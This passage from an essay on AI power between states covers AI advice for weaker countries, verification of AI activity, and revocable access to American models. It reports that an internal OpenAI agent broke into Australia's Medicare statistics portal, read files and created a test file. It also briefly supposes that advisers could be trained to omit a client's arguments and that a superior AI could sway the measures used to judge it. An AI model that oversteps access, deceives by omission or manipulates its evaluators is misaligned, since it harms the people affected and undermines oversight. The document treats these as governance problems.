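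People could also judge the AI by its results, as they judge a doctor whose reasoning they can't follow. Rost takes this idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and considers it the most promising route to legitimate government by AI. But he worries that a vastly superior system might be able to influence the measures people use to judge it. It would also be hard to know whether a prediction had been right. If a laboratory closed because the AI predicted it would cause an epidemic, and no epidemic followed, the superior power could claim that this proved the prediction right.

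### AI advisers for weaker states

Weaker states might overcome the gap in expertise by using AI themselves. A foreign ministry with six lawyers could have capable models search for evidence, inspect software and prepare its case. Small countries have borrowed expertise before. Nicaragua's legal team in its 1984 case against the United States included Abram Chayes, a Harvard professor who had been the State Department's chief lawyer under President Kennedy.

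Chayes could work against his own government because American law protected him and his duty was to his client. An AI adviser from a company in the superior power's territory would not have the same independence. That government could order the company to end the service or hand over Peru's questions, or it could have the model altered. To detect an alteration, Peru would need expertise as good as the model's, in which case it would hardly need the model.

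Peru could consult several AI models. If three models each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a flaw in the superior power's case, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8 per cent. But if all three learned from the superior power's own models, they may make the same mistakes, and the chance could still be close to 20 per cent. Rost also suggests that several AI systems with different aims could check one another, as a partial answer to the problem of a single superior system.

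In 2026, a country can get independent AI advice when it contests a decision. A country in a dispute with the United States can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, and one in a dispute with China can use an American model. Each model may be biased, but the two are unlikely to favour the same side. If one power were far ahead in AI, no independent adviser would be as good as that power's own AI.

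Weaker advisers could still help, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language so that a small program can verify every step, no matter how clever the author is. A tribunal could ask a superior power to present its claims in a form that others can check, such as proofs about how its software behaves or predictions that experts can test. This would work much better for claims about a computer program than for claims about a foreign government's intentions.

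Where such checks are impossible, Peru would have to trust its adviser. The adviser might make false statements, but a government that controlled it could also have it trained to leave out Peru's strongest arguments. The ministries that most needed help would be the least likely to notice the omission.

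## Transparency and verification

Nobody can punish a breach that stays secret, so almost any plan for limiting how a superior AI power uses AI includes a demand for transparency. The word covers four different things, and a power could offer one of them while refusing the rest.

Suppose the superior power has a government unit that uses AI to break into foreign networks. The power could publish the unit's rules, such as a ban on targeting hospitals. It could disclose capabilities, for instance by telling other governments that its newest model can take over a bank's systems without human help. It could give notice of harm by telling a country that the unit, or a company's runaway software, has been inside that country's networks. Or it could accept verification by letting someone it does not control check whether its statements about its rules, models and break-ins are true.

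### An openly announced master

Suppose a master becomes more open with his slave. He first posts the rules of the house. On Lovett's account, this helps if something holds the master to the rules, but this master can replace them. He then shows the slave his whip. The slave now knows exactly what the master can do to him and will probably try harder to please him.

A government that demonstrates a model capable of shutting down power grids informs its neighbours but can also frighten them. Disclosure can still help them repair their defences or learn that their fears were exaggerated.

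Disclosure and verification would not by themselves stop a superior AI power from dominating other states, because neither limits what it can do to them. A master who tells his slave each time he has searched the slave's belongings can still search them again. Letting a neighbour inspect the house and check the master's statements is worth more, because the master can no longer lie. But the inspection would also confirm that he still has the power to sell the slave.

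Rost adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's view that accountability consists of transparency, answerability and sanctionability. Rost defines answerability as having to justify one's decisions to an appropriate forum, and sanctionability as facing consequences for doing badly. Of these three, the master offers only transparency.

The loss the superior power can expect from breaking a promise depends on both the size of the penalty and the chance of discovery. That loss is zero if nobody can punish the breach, even with perfect transparency, or if nobody can discover it, however harsh the penalty.

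A country can use a right to contest decisions only if it is told about them, and other conditions also depend on information. A country with guaranteed access to a foreign model might receive a weakened version without knowing it. A country that wants to be able to leave a supplier needs to know how far behind the alternatives are. If a joint council governed the leading systems, members who could not examine those systems would have to rely on the leading power's account of them when voting.

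### The Medicare portal

In 2026 Australia learned that a country can depend heavily on whoever harmed it to report the harm. The American company OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent, a system that uses software and websites on its own to carry out tasks, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

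An OpenAI agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that ministers called the impact minor.

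Nobody in Canberra noticed the break-in. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, about 54 days after it happened, by going back through billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, the team emailed an inbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, receives security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email was sent.

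*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but conceded that its response "was not good enough". He also agreed that the breach at Services Australia "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

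By then OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of its records for similar incidents, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Australia could not have searched the records itself, because they belonged to OpenAI.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a duty to report AI breaches. They acknowledged that reporting was voluntary at the time, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). In November Albanese promised mandatory reporting and a regulator that could impose penalties, and his government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks such incidents, points out that the official review only recommended that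 the government "consider" mandatory reporting. The government did not publish the review's findings.

For Pettit, interference is intentional, so the break-in looks more like an accident. But OpenAI deliberately chose when to tell the victim, and Australia had no control over that choice. A reporting law would give Australia some control over companies that want to do business there. It would be little use against a foreign intelligence service, which breaks in on purpose and has no reason to tell the victim.

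### When only the strong can see

For at least 29 days, OpenAI, a foreign company, knew about a vulnerability in an Australian government server that the government did not know about. OpenAI showed no sign of wanting to exploit it, but a hostile state with the same knowledge could have used it or saved it for later.

Information that flows only to the stronger side makes invigilation easier, since a state must know what another is doing to stand ready to interfere. A country that runs its ministries on a foreign model may be sending its draft policies to servers in the supplier's territory. Rost warns that a far more capable AI governor might understand the people who are supposed to monitor it better than they understand it. Something similar could happen between a country and the state that supplies its AI.

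Inspections can also be one-sided. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers have no such duty, although they have voluntarily opened some civilian sites. A leading AI power could propose a similar treaty, under which inspectors would check that countries such as Brazil were not training dangerous models but would have no access to the leader's own laboratories. This might make the world safer, but it would also give the leader detailed information about the countries that might catch up with it.

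Inspections can become a cover for spying. In the 1990s United Nations teams searched Iraq for banned weapons, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the operation to eavesdrop on Iraqi officials. Although Iraq had lied to the inspectors for years, the case gives weaker states reason to be wary when a superior power offers to help with verification.

A fairer arrangement would open the leading power's sites to inspection at least as much as everyone else's, recruit inspectors from many countries, and give every member the same findings at the same time. Inspectors would collect only what they needed to check compliance with the agreed rule.

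### How inspectors could check AI activity

Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), find that states could eventually check one another's large-scale AI work in six largely independent ways. Some use security features in AI chips, some use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The researchers caution that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

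Large data centres are the easiest part of an AI programme to find because they need a great deal of electricity and cooling. Outsiders already estimate their size from satellite photographs and building permits. Inspectors allowed inside could count the chips and read the meters. The pattern of power use may also show whether a site is training a large model or answering users' questions. Training makes thousands of chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls together, while answering many users' questions usually produces a smoother curve.

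Compute accounting compares what a site's chips could have done with what its owner says they did. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Californian law that sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ training operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 might manage in practice, would need about 2.9 million days to reach that threshold, and 30,000 such chips could reach it in about 96 days. If the owner of a site that size says it spent those 96 days running hospital software, inspectors can tell that the site could have trained a frontier model instead, but not whether it did.

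To find out, they would need records of what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way of keeping them in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Inspectors keep a register of advanced chips from the factory onwards.
2. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is training. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the number.
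3. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the code and intermediate copies of the model.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, compare their fingerprints with the developer's record, and repeat small parts of the training to check that the record is genuine.

Random checks of a small share of chips can detect a large secret training run. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and uses 2,000 of them for such a run. If inspectors check 150 chips, the chance that they miss all 2,000 is about 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 5 per cent. But a power that already has a capable model needs far fewer chips to attack with it. If the attack uses 20 chips, the same check has only a 3 per cent chance of finding one, and that chip would be running a legal model. Verification is therefore much more promising for limits on training than for limits on use, though weaker states have at least as much to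 fear from use.

Like hardware locks, chip-based records are vulnerable because the owner has physical access to the chips. The TEE.fail attack can also forge the certificates meant to prove what software a machine is running. A register cannot account for chips that were never entered in it, which is a serious gap when the superior power has its own chip factories.

Resident evaluators, who would work inside the laboratory all year, would address some of this. They would see models that the company uses only internally and talk to the staff who train them, whereas most outside testers get temporary access to a model shortly before its release. The American Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors permanently at reactors since the late 1970s. Rival states have also accepted resident inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors lived near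 a missile plant in Utah and American inspectors near one in the Russian town of Votkinsk, and for thirteen years they monitored what left the gates.

Resident evaluators can become too friendly with their hosts, and their value depends on who appoints them. If the superior power's government can choose and dismiss them, they help its officials monitor its companies, but weaker states still have to trust that government's claims. The evaluators would also need access to classified government projects, where the uses that worry other countries are most likely to occur.

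| Method | What it can show | Ready? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are, and roughly how big | In use | Small or disguised sites |
| Data centre inspection | How many chips there are and how hard they work | Yes, if the owner agrees | What the chips are computing |
| Compute accounting | Whether a site could have trained a given model | Rough estimates only | Unregistered chips and small jobs |
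| Chip-based records | Whether a declared training run really happened as described | Mostly a proposal | Forged records, most misuse of finished models |
| Resident evaluators | What unreleased models can do | Feasible now, with consent | Projects closed to them |

### Why uranium is easier to inspect

IAEA inspectors mostly check how much plutonium and enriched uranium a country has against what it declares. They weigh the material, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. One goal is to detect within a month whether 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, about enough for a first bomb, has gone missing.

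AI has no physical material as easy to measure as plutonium. Plutonium is rare, radioactive and hard to make, whereas the parameters of a trillion-parameter model can fit on a portable drive and be copied without removing the original. Chips are easier to count, but the same chip can serve a hospital or a hacking unit. Developers also learn to train equally capable models with less computing, so any computing threshold in a treaty would become too generous over time. Inspection also carries a greater risk of theft, because an inspector with full access to a model could conceivably steal it, while one who looks at a reactor cannot leave with the fuel.

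Verification is somewhat easier because only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips. A register that started with these companies could cover most new chips, at least until the leading power had its own supply.

Nuclear safeguards failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s, even though part of it was at sites that inspectors visited for other purposes. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA drew up a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared places, in countries that accept it.

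Verification worked in 1992, when inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium figures did not add up. The country still expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006, because no one was willing to punish it severely enough to stop it. A superior AI power would be much harder to punish than North Korea.

### Secrets worth keeping

A superior power may have a good reason to refuse some kinds of disclosure, because details of a dangerous model can help others build or steal one. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Anthropic chose twelve American technology companies as its main partners and gave access to about forty other organisations. The British AI Security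 Institute tested the model and published its assessment. Politico spoke to eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic about the model. The German agency had not been able to run tests.

Giving more people access would have carried some risk. A European Commission spokesman gave no specifics when reporters asked how the Commission would protect such a model if it got access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

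One answer is to disclose what a model can do without disclosing how to build it. Other countries could learn from the British institute's assessment that they should hurry to repair their software, but not how to build Mythos. This separation is imperfect, because knowing that something can be built helps others build it. After 1945, some physicists said that the main secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built, which the bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed.

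Notice of harm can also come in stages. Security researchers often tell a software company privately about a flaw and publish the details after the company has had time to fix it. Google's Project Zero usually allows 90 days. The Australian officials wanted something similar. While they were still working on the Medicare portal, the head of security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. His request was reasonable, but it does not excuse the month in which OpenAI said nothing to the agency.

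Inspectors might be able to check a claim about a weapon or an AI model without learning its secrets. From 2007, Britain and Norway worked on a device that would measure the radiation from an object and show only a green or a red light, so that an inspector could confirm that it was a warhead without learning its design. A similar system for AI would run an agreed test on a model inside a sealed computer and report only whether it passed. Both sides would have to trust the computer, and current hardware is not trustworthy enough for a state with something important to lose.

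These methods reduce the conflict between transparency and security, but somebody still has to decide who gets access. Anthropic decided for Mythos, and a European agency had no right to test it. A superior power that shared its secrets only with friendly states would give every other state a reason to become friendlier. It would be better to settle in advance on a rule that gives a warning and time to prepare, before a new model is released, to any state whose hospitals or power grid it could endanger.

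### What the European Commission may inspect

The European Union has gone furthest in turning access to foreign models into a legal right. By May 2026 the Commission, its executive, had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos but still had no access, while OpenAI had voluntarily offered one of its models. On 2 August the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks.

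The AI Office can now demand documents from developers. If these are insufficient, or to investigate a serious risk to the Union, it can evaluate a developer's model. The European Commission's *Article 92* explains that the Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. A developer that ignores a request or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

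The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 29th according to Mondaq or the 24th according to Mätzler, whose firm represents developers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

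In practice, the Commission can see less than this suggests. In September it was still building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Mondaq describes a right to inspect premises and interview people in investigations of certain AI systems, but mentions no such right for the models themselves. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft procedural rules would have let the Commission inspect model weights and the computers that host them.

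Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still partly decide for themselves what counts as safe and when they have tested enough, so even an official with full access may only be checking whether a company met its own definition. She wants a public classification that would make these choices visible without dictating them. She also reports that Hungary has proposed placing European safety teams inside the leading laboratories. These teams would be resident evaluators whom the developers' home government did not appoint.

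The Act's definition leaves out models that a developer uses for research before placing them on the market. That could be a serious gap, since the agent in the Medicare case was internal. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that even models a company never releases may fall under the Act. Whether they do will matter more as companies keep their best systems for themselves. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission could therefore examine a chatbot that Americans sell in Belgium, but not a model that an American intelligence agency uses to break into Belgian ministries.

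The Commission's power over foreign developers comes from the size of the European market. A company could leave that market if it valued secrecy more than its European customers, and the American government has already threatened tariffs over European digital rules. But the Commission can fine companies without American approval, so it remains an external check on them as long as they want to sell in Europe.

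Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. They found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, and that almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate AI can act on what they find. The EU's AI Act lets companies that build products on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office about its developer, but it gives foreign governments no such right. A Peruvian ministry worried about an American model would therefore depend on EU officials sharing its concern.

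## Guaranteed access that cannot be withdrawn at will

A Peruvian ministry that runs its hospitals on an American model also has to worry about losing access to it. Governments in this position usually ask for guaranteed access, meaning that the superior AI power promises to keep supplying them and gives up the option of cutting them off at will. Several American allies asked for something like this in June 2026, after Washington showed it could take the best American models off the market in an evening. They did not get it, and a distinction from legal theory makes clear what was missing.

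### Four kinds of access

In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different legal relations, and he gave each its own name. Three of his relations, together with physical possession, cover the ways Peru's health ministry could have access to a foreign model.

The weakest form of access is permission, which Hohfeld called a privilege. A ministry with permission to use a supplier's model does nothing wrong by using it, but the supplier owes it nothing and can end the permission at any time. Hohfeld called this ability to change someone else's legal position a power.

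A contract gives the ministry a claim, because the supplier has a duty to provide the service. But if the supplier breaks the contract, courts usually make it pay damages and rarely force it to keep supplying. In the English case *Wood v. Leadbitter* (1845), a man bought a ticket to the grandstand at Doncaster races and the steward had him removed. The judges held that the steward could withdraw permission even from a paying customer, who could at most sue over the broken contract.

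If the only remedy for withdrawing access is damages, a superior power can withdraw it and pay. Suppose Peru pays $20 million a year for the model and the contract caps damages at one year's fees. Losing the model would cost Peru's hospitals $500 million, and the superior power would gain $100 million if Peru dropped a tax on foreign technology firms. The superior power could threaten to cut off the hospitals, and carrying out the threat would cost it at most $20 million in damages, even if it covered them itself. Damages would have to exceed $100 million to outweigh the gain, and few suppliers would sign such a contract.

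If the recipient has an immunity, the supplier has no legal power to end its access. An American president appoints federal judges but cannot dismiss them, so a White House letter dismissing one would have no legal effect. If Peru's hospitals had an immunity, an order cutting them off would be void, and a court could tell the company to keep the service running. Peru would still need the superior power to obey the court and that power's legislature to leave the immunity in place.

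Possession is a physical fact, not one of Hohfeld's legal relations. A ministry with a copy of the model on computers in Lima can run it whatever its legal position, and nobody abroad can take the copy back simply by deciding to.

Peru's contract is with a company, and the company's government has promised nothing. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, points out that a sanctions order overrides any contract. American cloud companies have tried to reassure foreign customers anyway. Amazon has a European cloud run by EU residents, and Microsoft has promised to challenge any order to suspend its European services and to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners. Chavez thinks such measures can slow a cut-off, make it harder to hide and give customers grounds to challenge it, but cannot prevent it.

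### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department administers most American export controls. He ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and was to apply "until further notice". Lutnick did not explain why it was necessary and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

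Key writes in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that Anthropic reportedly had ninety minutes to respond. It could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. The damage was limited because Fable had been available for only a few days, but Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had already built the models into their work had to stop mid-task.

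The government's reasons came out piecemeal. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an official who said that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release without success, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood the worry to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government published no evidence that would settle the matter.

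The letter's legal basis was also shaky. Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence users from countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to every foreigner. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, since the user receives only the model's answers. In 2016 Commerce had said that potential access to a technology was not a release of it.

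The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Trump administration had dropped a year earlier, put the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations under export control. Without it, Commerce had no published rule covering such a model, and Lutnick used a letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export control bureau, later told a congressional committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

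### Trusted partners

The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies met in France three days after the order. Macron said he had forcefully urged Trump not to keep the best AI for America, and warned that American firms might lose value if they could turn off access like a light, according to Newsday (2026). On the sidelines, several delegations talked to Lutnick about a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) quotes a diplomat who said the partners might be countries or companies. This left open whether an ally would have any standing of its own or would merely host some approved firms.

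Americans objected too. More than a hundred executives from companies such as Google and Adobe asked for the ban to end because it had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. On 23 June, Legion Legaltech sued the government. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the order was lawful.

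On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, exempting a list of organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5, which the general public had been using, stayed under the ban. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes the beneficiaries as a small group of American cybersecurity firms, so the first "trusted partners" were mostly American.

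Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with the government on protocols for its current and future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. He also wrote publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

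In Hohfeld's terms, foreign customers regained a permission, and the US government kept the power to end it. The exemption list also gave the holders it named only a permission.

### Pax Silica

In the same weeks the United States was recruiting allies for Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI. The EU signed in late June. France had held out until it received informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American export controls, for example on ASML's chipmaking machines, as Reiners (2026) explains in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*. When Roberto Viola, the Commission's senior digital official, went to Washington to sign, his main request was for guaranteed future access to American chips and models, but he came home without even an informal promise.

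The EU got a concession on ASML's machines, which America needs, but none on the American models that Europe needs. This is what one would expect from bargaining, and it is discouraging for countries that have nothing comparable to ASML to bargain with.

The EU still dealt fairly frankly with Washington, however, by Pettit's straight-talk test. In early July a Commission spokesman told a press briefing both that the EU hoped for access to Mythos and that its legislation was not up for negotiation. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) also quotes an Emirati minister who asked for partners to help set the standards instead of having them imposed. The EU has a market of some 450 million people, though, and a smaller country might have kept quiet about its laws.

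Washington seems to have tightened its control of access to frontier AI over the summer. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use new frontier models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that American agencies were testing Mythos for defence and digital espionage while European allies were still asking for it.

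### How likely and how possible

Reiners thinks European fears of an American "kill switch" are overblown. In his view, the June order was a hasty reaction to an alleged jailbreak, and officials used export controls because they had no other tool. He argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without hurting America's most profitable companies. *AI has granted America vast new powers*, an *Economist* article in the *Straits Times*, also suggests that the administration probably wanted the models off for everyone and barred foreigners to achieve that.

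They may well be right about the motive, but their argument is about P(W), how likely Washington is to want to cut off its allies. The June order suggests that P(I | W), how likely it is to succeed if it wants to, is close to 1. Anthropic thought the order was mistaken but obeyed it within hours. The fact that the cut-off was accidental is also fairly good evidence that Washington could do it deliberately, since it managed this without planning or consulting anyone.

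Reiners has a better point about cost, because a cost can restrain a government whatever it wants. Anthropic says that 80 per cent of its consumer use is outside the United States, and no administration would lightly destroy that business. But the cost is much lower when the target is small. Peru has about 0.4 per cent of the world's population and probably a smaller share of Anthropic's sales, so cutting off Peru alone would barely reduce the company's revenue.

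Washington has already used sanctions against a single target in this way. After it sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, reports said he had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court itself had decided to disconnect him. Chavez recounts that the company later corrected this testimony, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service altogether.

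Reiners wants Washington to guarantee Europeans access, but he thinks it prefers to keep the option of using its dominance when convenient.

### Fuel for Tarapur

India once relied on a guarantee of supply from a stronger state. In 1963 the United States agreed to help build a nuclear power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay, and to supply all the station's enriched uranium for thirty years. In return, India agreed to buy the fuel only from the United States. The agreement gave India a treaty-like claim to the fuel, much firmer than a commercial contract.

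India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a different reactor. Four years later Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which barred fuel exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection. The act gave existing customers about two years to comply. India refused, saying one side could not rewrite the agreement after both had signed it.

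The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had to license each shipment of nuclear fuel to India, split two to two on one application in 1978 and unanimously rejected two more in 1980. President Carter overruled it both times. The House of Representatives voted to stop the 1980 shipments, but the Senate let them go ahead by 48 votes to 46. In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

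Lovett and Pettit would probably disagree about this case. Congress had set a public rule that applied to every customer, with long notice, so India knew exactly how to keep its fuel. On Lovett's account, this made the power behind the cut-off less arbitrary than Lutnick's in June 2026. On Pettit's account, India was still dominated, because it had no say in a rule that changed the terms of the deal after India had built a power station that depended on it.

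Chavez wants Washington to write its promises about AI into statute, because the laws allowing a cut-off are permanent while a president can revoke an executive order overnight, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. A statute would be an improvement, but it would not have protected Tarapur's fuel supply, since the president wanted to keep that promise and Congress had passed the law that broke it. Hobbes's problem remains, because an immunity that rests on a country's own statutes lasts only until its legislature changes them.

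### The fuel bank

The IAEA, which carries out nuclear inspections, now also runs a reserve of fuel that no single supplier can close. Its fuel bank, in the Kazakh city of Ust-Kamenogorsk, holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill the core of one large reactor. Donors including the United States, the EU, Kuwait and an American charity paid about $150 million for it, and the IAEA owns the uranium. A member state can buy from the bank if:

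1. Its supply has stopped in exceptional circumstances and it cannot buy fuel elsewhere.
2. The IAEA has found that it has not diverted nuclear material, and no question about its compliance is before the agency's board.
3. It has an agreement that opens all its nuclear material to inspection.

The agency's director general decides whether a request meets these criteria. The buyer pays the market price in advance so the bank can restock.

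The bank would not have helped India in 1980, because India failed the third test, which is almost the same as the one Congress imposed. But a supplier that holds the fuel itself can also ask for a vote at the United Nations or a better trade deal in return, whereas the bank's director general has no such demands to make. India could attribute the bank's refusal to the rule and would have no reason to flatter anyone, which roughly satisfies Pettit's tough-luck test.

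No country has yet used the IAEA's fuel bank, so nobody knows how well it would work under pressure. It is a backup for a market with several sellers and would be of limited use if one country made all the fuel. Some developing countries suspected that it was meant to discourage them from enriching uranium themselves. When the agency's board approved it in 2010, 28 members voted in favour and none against, but Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and three others abstained.

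An equivalent for AI would hold copies of models on computers in a neutral country and run them for states that had lost their supply. The computing needed for essential services could be modest. If a small country's hospitals sent five million requests a day and each answer took 2,000 tokens (the word fragments a model produces), they would need ten billion tokens a day. A server with eight advanced chips that produces 5,000 tokens a second makes 432 million a day, so the hospitals would need about 23 servers, and perhaps three times as many to cover busy hours and repairs.

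Obtaining the models would be much harder. The superior power would have to deposit its best ones and keep depositing new ones, because a model is out of date within a year or so, while uranium keeps for decades. A deposited model is also easier to steal than uranium, and a thief who copied it would have it for good. Leading developers might agree to deposit older models. No leading AI power has proposed such a bank.

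### Models too dangerous to guarantee

One objection to guaranteed access is that somebody must be able to withdraw a dangerous model quickly. If users found a simple way to make Fable design a pathogen, a treaty that forced Anthropic to keep serving it would be indefensible. The administration's defenders say the June order was meant to allow this kind of withdrawal. The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, said the order was meant to keep infrastructure safe.

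The objection is correct, but it justifies only a power to withdraw models for being dangerous, not a power to withdraw them for any reason or none. Medicines regulators can take a drug off the shelves in a day, but they do so on grounds set out in law, they tell the public why, and the manufacturer can go to court. Few people would say that patients are at the regulator's mercy as a slave is at his master's, even though the regulator can deprive them of something they need.

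In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. Under Chavez's more detailed proposal for allies, the United States could cut one off only for reasons such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, stealing model weights or a serious breach of security. It would first give notice and a chance to fix the problem, and would say which law it was using. When the concern was a model's abilities and not a particular customer, it would have to choose the narrowest restriction that worked. Real emergencies would have a faster process.

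A government could abuse this scheme by calling every withdrawal an emergency. One safeguard would be to make emergency withdrawals lapse after, say, fourteen days unless outside reviewers confirmed them. Under that rule, the June order would have lapsed on 26 June without their approval. Another would be to require that any withdrawal justified by danger also apply to the superior power's own citizens. A jailbreak works equally well in Ohio and in Peru, so its danger alone does not explain an order that bars only foreigners. This rule would also give domestic customers a reason to object to withdrawals. Dutch holders of British debt were protected in a similar way in the eighteenth century, because British creditors also had a reason to object to a default.

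Outside reviewers could do this job today. Anthropic says that the British AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, so at least one foreign body already had the skill to judge whether the jailbreak was serious. Outside review would become harder if one country drew so far ahead that only its own experts could assess its models. Reviewers would also sometimes be wrong, and a dangerous model might stay available a few days too long. A superior power could therefore fairly ask that doubtful cases go its way at first, provided that the burden of proof shifted to it over time.

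No one can recall a model from a ministry's own computers once it turns out to be dangerous, so holding a copy is the most secure kind of access but the least suitable for the most dangerous models. States should probably be allowed to hold copies of models that have been widely used for at least a year without serious harm. For newer models, they should probably get access that the supplier can withdraw only on stated grounds.

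### The proposed guarantees

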